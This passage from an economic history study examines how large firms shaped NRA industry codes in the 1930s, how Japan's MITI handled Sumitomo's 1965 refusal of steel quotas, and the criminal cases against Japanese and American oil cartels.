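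Taylor quotes Donald Brand, who wrote a book on the NRA, as arguing that "diminishing moral enthusiasm" and strong economic incentives together produced the crisis. The incentives had existed since 1933, so on his account, too, the timing depends on a change in attitudes.

Even after compliance collapsed, firms remained exempt from antitrust law until May 1935. Taylor and Klein note that some industries could therefore have maintained effective cartels without the NRA's help. Industries with only a few large firms were the most likely to do so.

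## How the largest members came to control the rules

Industries with a few large firms had the best chance of maintaining a code, and the large firms were also well placed to decide what it required. They could write the first draft, outvote smaller members and sit on the body that interpreted the rules. They could also see the figures their rivals had to report and choose a quota formula that suited them.

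### Writing the first draft

Trade associations proposed most codes. Time reported that George Sloan, president of the Cotton Textile Institute, put a draft code on Roosevelt's desk before the Senate passed the Act.

Other drafts soon arrived too quickly for officials to review every clause. Taylor and Klein cite Donald Brand's count of more than 700 applications in the first six weeks, about 17 a day. In Brand's view, the early codes came closest to what an unrestricted cartel would have written.

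In principle, each draft went through two checks, which Taylor describes for the makers of wood-cased pencils. First, an NRA deputy administrator decided whether the draft fairly represented small firms, large firms, workers and consumers. Then anyone with an interest could testify at a public hearing.

The steel industry's draft passed both checks in five weeks. The industry's trade association, the American Iron and Steel Institute, submitted it on July 15, 1933, and Roosevelt approved the code on August 19. According to the official report in the National Recovery Administration's *Code of Fair Competition for the Iron and Steel Industry* (1933), the signers held 90 percent of the country's capacity for pig iron and steel ingots. Because that figure measures tonnage, it doesn't show how many small mills agreed.

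The Institute withdrew a section on employee representation plans at the hearing after much criticism. Protests against the price rules achieved less. Deputy administrator K. M. Simpson recommended a 90-day trial because of them, but wrote that the protesters had not "satisfactorily established their objections." He was asking critics to prove that a code would cause harm before it took effect.

### Votes, fees and data in the steel industry

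The steel code put the Institute's board of directors in charge. A company joined the code by signing a letter, but signing gave it no vote in choosing the directors. At members' meetings, each company had one vote for every full $500,000 of steel it had delivered to American customers in the previous calendar year, with a minimum of one vote. Members paid for the code's administration in proportion to their votes. The sales figures in this table, and the fee of $50 a vote, are invented.

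| Yearly sales | Votes | Fee | Fee per $1,000 of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1 | $50 | $0.50 |
| $900,000 | 1 | $50 | $0.06 |
| $10 million | 20 | $1,000 | $0.10 |
| $400 million | 800 | $40,000 | $0.10 |

The smallest company pays five times as much per dollar of sales as the largest, and gets one vote out of 822.

Only the directors could propose an amendment, and a majority of them had to agree, so small mills could not put a change to a vote on their own. An amendment needed three-quarters of all possible votes to pass, so absent members counted against it, and a company with just over a quarter of the votes could block any change by itself. A company that stayed out of the code had no vote, but the code still bound it as far as the Act allowed.

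One argument for weighting votes by sales is that large producers have the most to lose from a bad rule. If every firm has one vote, many small firms can impose rules on a few efficient ones, as Alexander believes happened in the macaroni industry.

The directors could also require each member to report its production, shipments, sales and unfilled orders, and could send accountants to check its books. They could not ask for trade secrets or customers' names, and they had to protect figures they considered confidential. But the rules did not stop the directors themselves from seeing the figures, and the directors' committees could include executives of member companies. An executive who learned that a rival had almost no unfilled orders would know it was a good time to approach the rival's customers or press the rival to accept a production cut.

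The directors' interpretation of the code was final for its members. A company that sold below its filed price owed damages of $10 a ton, but two-thirds of the board could waive them if they thought the violation was innocent and saw little point in collecting. Any damages the company paid went toward the other members' fees, in proportion to what each had been charged, so the largest of them benefited most.

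Trade associations also had a large role in the lumber code, whose executive officer had managed one of them. This overlap shows that the associations had influence, but not which members controlled them. Associations with thousands of small mills may have had to listen to small members more than the Steel Institute did.

### Quotas based on past output

The steel code set no quotas at first, but it let the directors limit production later if the president approved. Past output is an easy basis for quotas because it is on record and firms cannot change it afterwards. But quotas set this way favor firms that have stopped growing.

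Suppose two steelmakers each had a capacity of 100,000 tons in some earlier year and used all of it. The industry now limits every firm to 90 percent of that year's output. The first steelmaker's capacity has not changed, so it makes 90,000 tons and idles 10 percent of its plant. The second has grown by a quarter, to 125,000 tons. It may also make only 90,000 tons, so it idles 28 percent. In general,

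idle share = 1 − q / (1 + g)

where q is the quota as a share of past output and g is the growth in capacity since then. A firm that opened after the base year gets no quota at all unless the rules make an exception.

If the two firms split the same 180,000 tons by present capacity, both would run at 80 percent, making 80,000 and 100,000 tons. Using past output therefore transfers 10,000 tons from the growing firm to the other. Sumitomo, a fast-growing Japanese steelmaker, made a similar complaint about its quota in 1965.

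Quotas based on capacity give firms that expect them a reason to build plants they do not need. The American steel code prevented this by forbidding new furnaces, but the ban also made it harder for small producers to catch up with large ones. Critics have similarly argued that an antitrust exemption for AI developers would protect incumbents.

Large German coal companies could gain quotas by buying mines. Mine owners in the Ruhr founded the Rhenish-Westphalian Coal Syndicate in 1893. It sold its members' coal through a joint agency and gave each member a quota. A company that bought another mine could acquire its quota, close it and produce the coal at a cheaper mine. In the early 1900s, several companies bought and closed small mines in the southern Ruhr for their quotas.

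An invented example shows why both owners might agree to such a sale. Coal sells for 12 marks a ton, and a small mine with a yearly quota of 100,000 tons produces it for 11 marks a ton, earning its owner 100,000 marks a year. A large company with spare capacity can produce the same coal for 8 marks a ton and earn 400,000 marks. Any payment worth between 100,000 and 400,000 marks a year therefore leaves both owners better off. If the large company already had a quota of 800,000 tons, the purchase raises its output to 900,000 tons without changing the syndicate's total.

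The lower production cost is a real gain, but coal buyers may not benefit from it because the syndicate still sets the price. Competition might also have closed the small mine, but the large company would have had to win the mine's customers by offering them a better deal.

### The Darrow board

By early 1934, Senators Gerald Nye and William Borah were complaining that the NRA's codes hurt small businesses. On March 7, *Executive Order 6632* (Roosevelt, 1934) created the National Recovery Review Board to investigate. Roosevelt instructed the board to report whether any code promoted or permitted monopolies, or oppressed or discriminated against small enterprises, and to recommend changes. The board could use the NRA's records.

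Clarence Darrow, then 76 and the most famous defense lawyer in the country, chaired the National Recovery Review Board. According to *Clarence Darrow and the National Recovery Review Board* (Hannon, 2010), Johnson expected the board to report to him and told Darrow, "I am the big cheese here." Darrow went to Roosevelt, who agreed to receive the reports himself. Darrow also turned down Johnson's offer of NRA staff.

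In less than four months, the board held 57 public hearings, reviewed 3,375 complaints and investigated 34 codes, which covered more than half the workers in industries with codes. Darrow said in the Senate Finance Committee's *Investigation of the National Recovery Administration* (1935) that he took the largest codes first because he expected the board to be short-lived.

The board's first report covered eight industries, including steel, coal and electrical manufacturing, and found that the codes promoted monopolies and hurt small firms. The film industry's code drew the most complaints, and the board called monopolistic practices there "bold and aggressive." Its third report concluded that virtually all 34 codes had given the "more powerful and more profitable interests" a chance to take or extend control of an industry. In *NRA From Within* (Thompson and Van Kleeck, 1934), William Thompson,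 a member of the board and Darrow's former law partner, wrote that the largest producers dominated the code authorities in every industry the board investigated.

Johnson called the first report superficial, intemperate and inaccurate. He told Roosevelt that the board had spent a few hours on codes that the NRA had negotiated for days or weeks, and recommended abolishing the board. The administration withheld the report for 17 days, then published it on May 20 with Johnson's reply. On the same day it published a separate statement by Darrow and Thompson advocating socialized ownership of industry. As Hannon points out, the statement contradicted the board's report, and Johnson used it to discredit the board.

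Johnson had an interest in defending the codes, but John Sinclair, a banker on the board, made much the same criticism. He refused to sign the first report and wrote his own. He objected that the board had no professional staff with expertise in the codes or economic research, and that it had heard mostly one side.

Lowell Mason, the board's lawyer, later defended its methods. He said Darrow notified the code authorities of hearings and let them cross-examine witnesses, which the NRA did not do at its own hearings. But the board could not compel anyone to appear. A steel company's lawyer left after Darrow told him to stop asking preliminary questions, and the oil company that Darrow mentioned to the senators appeared for only half a day.

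Darrow also told the senators that he had formed a tentative view that the NRA favored the rich before taking any evidence "in the regular way." When Senator James Couzens asked for specific cases of damage to small firms, Darrow could not give definite examples and referred to the many letters the board had received. Mason said the board had turned these letters over to the NRA, so the NRA could have checked many of the complaints.

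The board's evidence shows that many small firms believed the codes harmed them, and the steel code's voting rules support the board's claim that large companies could control a code. The evidence is much weaker on how many firms the codes harmed and how badly, because the board chose the largest codes, relied heavily on people who had complained, and had no comparison with similar firms outside the codes. Darrow himself said that small businesses would have suffered without the NRA, though less.

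Even tight control of a code did not guarantee high prices. According to the review of Taylor's book in *Book Reviews*, Taylor found little evidence that code authorities could sustain agreements that cut output significantly and raised prices well above the competitive level.

### Small firms that needed low prices, and small firms that feared them

Darrow thought minimum prices were the main way the codes hurt small firms. His example was small tire makers, who could not afford to advertise and instead sold through department stores. If a small maker had to charge as much as a famous brand, he argued, customers would choose the brand. In April 1934 a New Jersey court fined Jacob Maged, an immigrant tailor, $100 and sentenced him to 30 days in jail for pressing a suit for 35 cents when the code required 40. Hannon cites an account that Maged served three days and apparently never paid the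 fine.

Other small firms, such as the high-cost macaroni plants, wanted minimum prices, which their large, efficient rivals allegedly broke. A code's effect on small firms depended on why they were small. A minimum price protected the macaroni plants, whose main weakness was their high costs, but it took away the one advantage of Darrow's tire makers, which was charging less.

Kronstein and Leighton's *Cartel Control* describes a German wire cartel whose technologically weak members urged the government to support existing prices. If prices had collapsed, the stronger members could have taken control of the few remaining firms. In 1931 the German coal industry asked the government to release it from its cartel obligations so that competition would force backward companies to improve or close. A cartel could thus help large coal companies buy out small mines in one period and protect inefficient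 companies in another.

### Safeguards and their results

The government representatives that the NRA sent to code authorities could not vote. In steel, Johnson and one or two people he appointed could attend the directors' meetings, inspect their records and recommend changes. Under the code, his appointees could not have interests "antagonistic" to the industry's, which could have excluded a representative of steel buyers. The president could cancel the code if he disliked what he learned, but cancelling the entire code was a drastic way to deal with one unfair clause.

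Time's *Recovery* reported that steelmakers could have asked for a new hearing when the 90-day trial ended but chose not to. Simpson had predicted that the price rules would probably bring "substantial increases in profits," even as he certified that the code would not permit monopolies.

Publishing the board's minutes might have helped small mills and customers challenge the directors. The government's representatives could read the board's records, and the NRA received summaries of members' reports, but the code's rules on administration did not require the directors to publish their minutes. The steel case therefore cannot show whether publication would have restrained them.

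Another possible remedy for firms that had no part in writing a code was an exemption. The National Recovery Administration (1936) lists an executive order of July 15, 1933, on exemptions for such firms, and another of October 23 for towns with fewer than 2,500 people. An exemption could free a firm from a rule, but gave it no more say over the rules that bound its competitors.

Outside reviewers were more independent. The Federal Trade Commission reported to the Senate on steel in *Practices of the steel industry under the Code* (1934), and the Darrow board also reviewed steel. Roosevelt abolished the board on June 30, 1934, two days after its third report. A 1935 Brookings Institution study concluded that the board was poorly equipped to gather and analyze evidence but had been very important in keeping doubts about the codes before the public and the NRA. A later scholar whom Hannon quotes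 went further, concluding that the board played a major role in the NRA's downfall because it gave small businesses a platform and stirred up opposition in Congress.

Complaints had already jumped in April, before the Darrow board's first report came out on May 20, so its published findings cannot have started the compliance crisis. They could still have made Congress less willing to renew the Act. Kronstein and Leighton argue that European officials often accepted the cartels' idea of the public interest because the law did not define it. American officials had a clearer standard, since the Act barred them from approving codes that promoted monopolies or oppressed small firms. However, the officials who attended the steel directors' meetings could see the records but could not vote. The Darrow board was independent, but it could not compel testimony and had too little time to check what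 it heard.

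## Japan's 1965 steel cutback and the limits of informal enforcement

MITI had no legal power to decide how much steel a company made, but it controlled how much coking coal each company could import. In November 1965 Sumitomo Metals refused to follow a production quota that suited its larger rivals, and MITI threatened to cut its coal imports. The dispute became the standard example of how Japanese officials enforced informal guidance, although scholars disagree about whether the threat worked.

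### Why the steelmakers went to MITI

Japan's steelmakers had tried to control prices before they tried to control output. From June 1958, under MITI's guidance, they met every month and announced uniform list prices. But they sold about 90 percent of their steel through middlemen, mostly large trading companies, and negotiated the real prices privately. According to a 1977 staff report by the US FTC, those prices fell so far below the list in the recessions of 1962 and 1965 that the system virtually collapsed.

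Output was easier to watch. During the 1962 recession, MITI and the industry's trade federation ran a monitoring committee with staff at 53 plants of 28 companies. Another committee followed in August 1965.

In 1965, the six largest steel producers (Yawata, Fuji, Nippon Kokan, Kawasaki, Kobe and Sumitomo Metals) agreed to cut production. Miwa and Ramseyer, who reconstructed the dispute from newspapers of the time, date the agreement to July 12. From July to September, each company would produce at 90 percent of its rate between October 1964 and March 1965, when no limits had applied.

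A private agreement would have exposed the companies to criminal penalties under antitrust law, and none of them could have enforced it. A statutory recession cartel would have removed the criminal risk, but they believed it would not bind them either. They asked MITI to endorse their plan instead, hoping its endorsement would protect them from prosecution and hold each company to its quota. Miwa and Ramseyer think the companies were wrong on both points, and the courts later convicted oil refiners who had fixed prices under MITI's supervision.

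The companies may have underestimated the recession cartel. According to the FTC, members of an approved cartel set up a conference that allotted quotas, collected monthly production and sales records, and could penalize a firm that exceeded its quota. But the JFTC would first have had to approve the cartel, and Sumitomo could have declined to join.

### Sumitomo's objections

Sumitomo accepted its quota in July as an emergency measure, but it wanted a larger one. Its share of Japan's crude steel had risen from 5.8 percent in 1960 to 10.1 percent in 1965, the biggest gain among the six. *The Development of Japan Steel Industry in Post-War and Entrepreneurship* (Hamada, 2014) lists the blast furnaces behind this growth. In April 1965, the company lit the third furnace at its Wakayama works, with more capacity than the first two combined. The base period for the quotas had ended in March, so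 they did not reflect the new furnace's output.

Sumitomo's president, Hosai Hyuga, also accused Yawata and Fuji of obtaining extra quota in the name of Tokai Steel, a company Fuji had set up with business leaders in Nagoya. He argued that market shares should change with each firm's efforts. Fuji's president, Shigeo Nagano, opposed him most strongly. Hamada therefore sees the quarrel with MITI as the visible part of a contest between the established steelmakers and the companies catching up with them.

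Sumitomo's main demand was to exclude exports from the quota, because it exported more than the other companies. Steel shipped overseas did not lower prices in Japan, so the exemption would not necessarily have defeated the purpose of the cut, but Sumitomo would have benefited from it most.

The six companies negotiated through the summer and autumn without settling the matter, and in November Sumitomo announced that it would no longer cooperate. It planned to produce about 10 percent more than its quota. If the autumn quota was still 90 percent of the earlier rate, Sumitomo planned to produce at about 99 percent of that rate.

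MITI told Sumitomo to accept the level the other five firms wanted. Sumitomo replied that only the firms themselves should decide on cutbacks. On November 19 the ministry's top official, Vice-Minister Shigeru Sahashi, announced that MITI would use its powers to limit Sumitomo's coal imports. Johnson (1982), in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*, quotes Sahashi as calling it "utterly self-centered" to think that government should only provide a favorable environment for industry and never tell it what to do. Sumitomo said it would sue immediately if MITI punished it.

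### Whether cutting the coal could have worked

Blast furnaces use coke, made from coking coal, to turn iron ore into pig iron, which steelworks then convert into steel. Sumitomo had two months' supply of coal in reserve. Suppose it needs one unit of coal a month to produce its quota. It then has two units in stock and uses 1.1 units a month at its planned output. If MITI lets it import *a* units a month, the stock lasts for

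months = 2 / (1.1 − a)

Miwa and Ramseyer calculate the first of these cases, in which MITI supplies all the coal needed to produce the quota but none for production above it. The same formula can be used to calculate the others.

| Coal allowed, as a share of what the quota requires | Coal taken from stock each month | Months until the stock runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.10 | 20 |
| 90 percent | 0.20 | 10 |
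| 75 percent | 0.35 | 5.7 |
| 50 percent | 0.60 | 3.3 |
| None | 1.10 | 1.8 |

The companies were arranging the cutback one quarter at a time, so a mild penalty would have been almost useless. To empty Sumitomo's coal stock within six months, MITI would have had to supply about 25 percent less coal than the quota required. It would then have been punishing Sumitomo by denying it the coal to produce even its permitted output. A complete ban would have worked in less than two months, but it would have risked shutting down one of the country's largest steelmakers for exceeding its quota by 10 percent.

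Japan had freed most imports, including pig iron, by 1963, so Sumitomo said it would buy pig iron abroad if MITI withheld the coal. This would have kept its steelmaking going, at least for a time, while its own blast furnaces stood idle. Idle furnaces would have been expensive, since Sumitomo had borrowed $33 million from the World Bank in 1958 for the first Wakayama furnace and related equipment. MITI never tested this plan; it allotted Sumitomo all the coal it needed for its quota.

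### The settlement and the second refusal

By December 3 MITI was saying it would consider excluding exports from the limits. The minister met Hyuga on December 27, and they completed a settlement in mid-January 1966. Sumitomo had exceeded its October to December quota by 88,000 tons, of which it had exported 55,000. The industry ignored the exported steel and deducted the other 33,000 tons from Sumitomo's January to March quota. Sumitomo paid no fine, so its excess sales in Japan were in effect an advance on the next quarter's quota.

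Demand for steel recovered during 1966, and Sumitomo asked the other companies to end the limits, but they refused. In late August Sumitomo's president announced that if they continued the cuts into October, "we have no intention of complying." Within days MITI ended the limits, a month before the quarter ended. The FTC reports that from August 1966 MITI published a quarterly demand forecast and let each company submit its own production plan, without allotting quotas.

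### Who won

Most accounts in English say that MITI won. Johnson wrote that Sumitomo backed down, though he noted that its export quota also rose. The economists Richard Caves and Masu Uekusa wrote in 1976 that MITI summoned the company's president "and wisdom prevailed." Elsewhere in the book, they wrote that the ministry retaliated by limiting Sumitomo's access to imported coal. Yoshikawa, who misdated the dispute to 1975, concluded that the threat to the coal quota eventually forced Sumitomo to yield.

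The legal scholar Frank Upham gave the fullest version of this reading in 1987. In his account, the other steelmakers treated Sumitomo as a pariah, and by December Hyuga was visiting their presidents to promise his cooperation. The company gained only a wider choice of base periods for its quota in the next fiscal year. Upham considered this a minor concession because the limits ended that August.

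Miwa and Ramseyer argue that this history is false. They say Sumitomo had always favored limits on domestic sales and wanted exports left out, that the January settlement left them out, and that MITI never punished the company. They believe later scholars mistook the ministry's face-saving press releases for fact, and they found only two exceptions among Western writers. John Haley wrote that Sumitomo made MITI withdraw the threat to the company's imports and increased its share of production. Kent Calder wrote that Sumitomo went ahead with its expansion plans despite strong pressure. Calder was writing about new capacity, so his account does not settle who gave way over the quota.

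The reported terms favor Miwa and Ramseyer on the main issue. Caves and Uekusa's claim about coal is true only in the weak sense that MITI gave Sumitomo no extra coal for its excess output. But Sumitomo did make concessions by accepting the deduction of 33,000 tons and returning to the domestic limits for several months. The "minor concession" Upham describes could also have been valuable to a company with a large new furnace if the limits had lasted.

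The second refusal is weaker evidence of Sumitomo's strength than the first, because demand was rising and MITI may have been ready to drop the limits anyway. Sumitomo's later growth doesn't show how strong it was at the time either. Hamada puts its share of crude steel at 12.0 percent in 1970, which shows that the episode did it no lasting harm, but by then it had had more than three years to expand since the limits ended.

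Better evidence would include MITI's coal allotments to each company, the quotas before and after the settlement with exports listed separately, and a record of the December 27 meeting. The order of the concessions matters most. If Hyuga promised to cooperate only after MITI had offered to exempt exports, he accepted a bargain that met his main demand. If he gave way first, the threat or the other steelmakers' hostility may have moved him. Newspapers are better evidence of that order than later summaries, but their reporters also depended on what the two sides chose to tell them.

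### Idemitsu's refusal

The oil refiners' trade association, the Petroleum Federation, faced a similar revolt at the same time. It was trying to maintain production limits, but one refiner, Idemitsu Kosan, refused to follow them. In January 1966 the federation asked MITI to make Idemitsu comply.

MITI had more legal authority over refiners than over steelmakers. The Petroleum Industry Act of 1962 allowed it to refuse permission for a new refinery, review annual production plans and advise firms to cut output. Upham thought the ministry needed only to remind a stubborn refiner of such powers. But when members of parliament asked in 1962 whether MITI would use its control of refining capacity for other purposes, a ministry official answered that this would be undesirable.

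According to Miwa and Ramseyer, MITI pleaded and negotiated with Idemitsu but never threatened it. By September 1966 the ministry had abandoned the limits, and Idemitsu, which had left the federation, rejoined it. Newspapers would probably have missed a private warning, and a company planning to build a refinery might have felt pressure without one. But Idemitsu held out until the limits ended, so whatever pressure MITI applied was not enough to make it comply.

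### When an unrelated power is a credible penalty

Miwa and Ramseyer state that, to their knowledge, MITI had never even threatened to use its trade powers to enforce an unrelated policy before 1965. Yoshikawa describes an earlier case from 1952, when the price of cotton yarn was falling. The ministry recommended that the major spinning mills together produce no more than 150,000 bales a month, and set a maximum for each mill. It also said it would cut the raw cotton imports of any mill that disobeyed. All the mills complied, and the price soon stabilized.

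The cotton threat was stronger than the coal threat because spinners had fewer legal alternatives while the government rationed foreign exchange. It wasn't absolute, because spinners could also buy raw cotton on a resale market, which Miwa and Ramseyer describe as thriving in the 1950s. That market supplied hundreds of tiny firms whose unregistered spindles made nearly 15 percent of the industry's output by 1961. The mills may also have obeyed because most of them wanted a joint cut. If so, the threat only had to assure them that their rivals would comply, and it didn't have to be strong enough to defeat a determined opponent like Sumitomo.

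Sumitomo's promise to sue also mattered because the law might have been on its side. Upham doubted this, arguing that the company could not have sued until MITI refused it an import permit, and that it would then have struggled to prove that MITI had abused such vaguely defined powers. No court decided the point in 1965, but one considered a related question in 1969.

A Japanese group wanted to show industrial equipment at trade fairs in Beijing and Shanghai. Some of the equipment was on a list of goods that the United States and its allies had informally agreed not to sell to communist countries, so MITI refused an export permit. On July 8, 1969, the Tokyo District Court held the refusal illegal. It reasoned that the constitution protects the right to choose an occupation, and that the government can restrict this right only where a statute clearly authorizes it. The foreign exchange law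 let MITI refuse exports for "direct economic reasons," and the court found the risk of American retaliation too indirect to count.

The court's reasoning would have helped Sumitomo, since coal imports had little direct connection with how competitors divided steel output. But it came from a single trial court, in a case about exports and diplomacy. MITI could have argued that a slump in steel was a more direct economic concern than American anger.

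Later rulings against local governments were firmer. Suburban towns had been asking developers to donate land or money for schools, and withholding building permits or water from those who refused. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that a city could not withhold permits from a developer who refused to comply, and that it owed damages for the delay. In 1989 the court upheld the criminal conviction of the mayor of Musashino, a Tokyo suburb, for denying water to a developer. These rulings weakened such threats but did not eliminate them. A developer paying interest on an empty site might still have found it cheaper to donate than to wait for a judgment. Sumitomo, by contrast, had a stock of coal that gave it time to go to court.

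In April 1962, American officials showed how effective unrelated powers can be when they work within days. The FTC describes how the government responded after U.S. Steel and several other producers announced price increases of about 3.5 percent. President Kennedy denounced the increases, congressional committees and federal agencies began four antitrust investigations, and the Defense Department started moving its steel purchases to companies that had not raised prices. On the third day, Bethlehem Steel canceled its increase, and U.S. Steel followed that afternoon.

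As a customer, the Defense Department could immediately move its orders to producers that had kept their old prices. It could do this without depriving anyone of an essential material, so the penalty was easier to carry out than a ban on Sumitomo's coal. But the same staff report found no evidence that such public pressure reduced the steel industry's profits between 1961 and 1975. One possible reason is that officials reacted to announced list prices, while companies could also raise what customers paid by reducing discounts or adding extra charges.

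## Whether official encouragement protects firms from prosecution

The steelmakers had hoped that MITI's endorsement would protect firms from prosecution, and two cases against Japan's oil industry later tested this in court. On September 26, 1980, the Tokyo High Court convicted 12 oil companies and 14 executives of fixing prices. In a separate judgment it acquitted the industry's trade association, the Petroleum Federation, of illegally limiting output. MITI had been closely involved in both schemes.

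### Five price increases

Oil supplied about three-quarters of Japan's primary energy in 1973, and Japan imported almost all of it. OPEC, the exporting countries' organization, had been pushing up crude prices since 1970. In October 1973, after war broke out in the Middle East, six Persian Gulf states raised official prices sharply, in one case by 70 percent from the start of the month.

The companies had begun fixing prices well before this shock. The Tokyo High Court found that they made five agreements from December 1972 to November 1973, only the last of which came after the October increase. The first added ¥1,000 to the price of a kiloliter of gasoline, and the last set that price ¥10,000 above its June 1973 level.

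A study group drawn from five of the companies worked out how much to ask for. For January 1973, it calculated that dearer crude had added ¥924 a kiloliter to costs, of which the companies had already recovered ¥480. OPEC's next increase would add ¥135. MITI had told the industry to absorb 10 cents a barrel itself, which came to ¥240. The average increase was therefore

924 − 480 + 135 − 240 = ¥339

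or about ¥340 a kiloliter. The companies then divided this among their products, sparing household kerosene because MITI had capped its price.

In February 1971 MITI told the Federation to contact the ministry before raising prices, and officials cleared all five increases in advance. They refused to drop the 10-cent rule and demanded figures for the whole industry. In June 1973 they asked the companies to postpone an increase for a month, partly because parliament was in session.

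The companies also hid what they were doing. The JFTC had investigated their 1971 price increase, so they began to meet without the Federation's staff and kept no minutes. Two companies with foreign ties stayed away because they feared the JFTC, but the chairman told them the result of each meeting.

### The JFTC's referral

On February 5, 1974, the JFTC issued a formal recommendation to the 12 companies over the cartel. They accepted it, but ten days later the JFTC still filed a criminal accusation, which prosecutors needed before they could bring charges. According to Yoshikawa, the JFTC had never sought criminal penalties for a cartel before, and its chairman, Toshihide Takahashi, wanted business and the public to recognize that cartels were crimes.

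Some of the companies later sued to cancel the JFTC's decision. They argued that their acceptance was invalid, and that they had wanted to refuse but were struggling with public hostility to the industry. The Tokyo High Court dismissed their claims.

### Asking for a maximum and agreeing to charge it

The executives mainly argued that they had agreed only on a request to MITI. The High Court rejected this and treated the increases as the industry's own initiative. On February 24, 1984, the Supreme Court of Japan upheld most of the convictions but gave more weight to MITI's role. It accepted that companies could hardly raise prices in practice without the ministry's approval, so banning all joint discussion would have been unreasonable. They could pool their data and agree on a maximum increase to request, provided that each company remained free to decide whether and how much to raise its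 own prices.

Suppose MITI approves an increase of up to ¥1,000 a kiloliter. One company may add ¥1,000 and another only ¥600 to win customers. But if the companies agree in advance to all add ¥1,000 on February 1, they commit a crime, even though the ministry approved that figure. The justices found that the oil executives had made such an agreement.

The economic difference between the two can be small, because a shared maximum gives every company an obvious price to aim for. A court therefore needs evidence of what the companies promised one another. Here the companies had sent their branches nearly uniform instructions soon after each meeting, and these largely matched the agreed amounts and dates. The executives had also admitted the agreements to prosecutors, although the justices criticized the written statements for barely mentioning MITI.

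The court set a general test for price guidance that had no direct basis in the Petroleum Industry Act of 1962. Such guidance is lawful if circumstances require it, officials use socially acceptable methods, and it does not substantially conflict with the Antimonopoly Act's ultimate aims of protecting consumers and promoting a healthy, democratic economy. Companies that agree to follow lawful guidance do not break the law, even if their agreement looks like a cartel. MITI's guidance passed the test because officials were trying to restrain prices in an emergency. The executives' defense failed because MITI had limited how far prices could rise, and agreeing to raise prices together to the limit was not cooperation with that guidance.

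The court convicted the executives for doing something that MITI's informal guidance did not ask of them, so Miwa and Ramseyer go too far in concluding from the case that following such guidance was a crime. But the justices read "contrary to the public interest" in the Act as normally covering any restraint on free competition, and left room to weigh other interests only in exceptional cases. They also held that the crime was complete as soon as the companies agreed, whether or not anyone raised a price or the agreement included penalties for cheating.

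Later guidance did not cancel an earlier agreement. In a case about the 1971 increase, the industry argued that MITI's later guidance had replaced the industry's own decision and restored competition within the ministry's limits, but the Supreme Court of Japan dismissed the appeal.

### The two companies and one executive cleared on appeal

One of the cleared companies, the smallest of the 14 distributors, had about 1.5 percent of the market. Its executive had taken part in all five rounds, and the court found no sign that he had objected. But the company sold no jet fuel, and a contract tied its gasoline price to an official index. It sold about two-thirds of its other products to four trading houses, which knew its costs and negotiated prices with it. Its increases differed from the agreed ones in size and timing, and no other company complained.

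The justices acquitted both him and the company because they thought he might have attended only to help prepare the request to MITI. A record of setting its own prices protects a firm in this position better than anything an official has told it.

The second company escaped because it had merged into a dormant company in December 1973 to change the face value of its shares. Legally, the company that joined the price agreements no longer existed, and the court held that criminal liability did not pass to its successor. Its executive remained guilty. The appeal left ten companies and 13 executives convicted.

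### Why the court acquitted the Petroleum Federation

MITI had done much more to encourage joint limits on output. Under the Petroleum Industry Act, it published a supply plan but could only advise refiners to follow it. Refiners' draft plans for the second half of fiscal 1962 exceeded the supply plan by 25 percent.

The minister had already told parliament that he wanted the industry to adjust output voluntarily first, with officials stepping in if talks failed. In July 1962 the ministry wrote to the Federation asking it to secure its members' cooperation. The Federation then divided the crude oil that refiners could process for the home market, using a formula that MITI had supplied:

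refiner's share = (s + p + k) / 3

where s is its share of fuel sales, p its share of past processing and k its share of capacity. A growing refiner with 8 percent of sales, 9 percent of past processing and 13 percent of capacity would get 10 percent.

The criminal case covered two later allocations, which the Federation allegedly made in October 1972 and April 1973. They limited 25 refiners, which did about 97 percent of the country's processing, to 92.4 million kiloliters in one half-year and 87.4 million in the next. Like most of the price agreements, both came before the oil shock.

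According to Yoshikawa, the High Court held that officials could generally guide companies individually but could not invite them to act together. The allocations were therefore illegal despite MITI's involvement. The court nevertheless acquitted the Federation because the circumstances had given the Federation legitimate grounds to believe its conduct was lawful. It also acquitted the Federation's president and the chairman of its supply committee.

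The Tokyo High Court considered evidence on both sides of whether the Federation knew its conduct might be illegal. The Federation had stopped publishing certain material and handled documents cautiously, which suggested that it knew of the legal risk. But MITI had watched it coordinate output since the Act took effect, and monitored what refiners produced.

The court also found that MITI had pressured a refiner that refused to cooperate. The published judgment conceals the refiner's name, but the dates match Idemitsu. The refiner left the Federation in November 1963 because it could not fully use a new refinery. It accepted a compromise in January 1964, after MITI said it would issue a formal recommendation. In fiscal 1966 the ministry treated it unfavorably when granting equipment permits, partly to punish it for the affair. This finding is hard to reconcile with Miwa and Ramseyer's claim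 that MITI never threatened Idemitsu, although they were describing the dispute of 1966. It also makes the Federation's belief easier to understand, since refiners had seen what happened to one that refused.

In the price case, the Supreme Court of Japan rejected the same defense. The evidence suggested that the executives knew they were breaking the law, and MITI had not asked them to raise prices together. The justices did not review the output case because the acquittal was already final. It therefore remained uncertain whether a ministry could ever lawfully invite joint action. The High Court had said that it generally could not, while the Supreme Court accepted that firms might lawfully agree to follow proper guidance. Either way, a trade association would find it harder to claim an honest mistake after 1980.

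### How much the convictions cost

The High Court gave the executives suspended prison terms of four to ten months and fined the companies between ¥1.5 million and ¥2.5 million each. With the price increase agreed in November 1973, a company would have taken in an extra ¥2.5 million by selling only 250 kiloliters of gasoline, though much of that money went toward more expensive crude oil.

Consumers had trouble recovering their losses for a related reason. Multinational Monitor (1981) reported that courts in two civil cases found that the companies had formed a cartel but awarded no damages, because OPEC might have caused the price increases. A separate group of 343 Tokyo consumers settled out of court.

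Parliament strengthened the penalties in 1977 by requiring the JFTC to collect a surcharge from members of price cartels. Yoshikawa gives the rate for manufacturers as 2 percent of sales during the cartel. A manufacturer with ¥10 billion in such sales would owe ¥200 million, or 80 times the largest fine in the oil case. Criminal cases are still uncommon. The JFTC's investigation of eight diesel distributors in September 2025 was its first criminal probe in about three years (Tanaka, 2025, *Japan's raid on alleged diesel cartel triggered by scale of collusion*).

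### Officials who knew and did nothing

American oil companies had tried a similar defense four decades earlier, in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940). In early 1935, while the NRA's petroleum code was in force, large companies in the Midwest began buying surplus gasoline from small refiners, whose cheap sales were pulling prices down. Each large company bought from one or more small refiners, called its "dancing partners." The purchases continued into 1936, after the NIRA had lapsed.

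The companies pointed out that federal officials had known about the program and wanted higher prices. The US Supreme Court upheld the convictions of 12 companies and five individuals. It reasoned that even if officials had "winked at" the program, Congress had specified how firms could obtain immunity under the NIRA, and these companies had not obtained it. Any approval would in any case have expired with the Act in June 1935.

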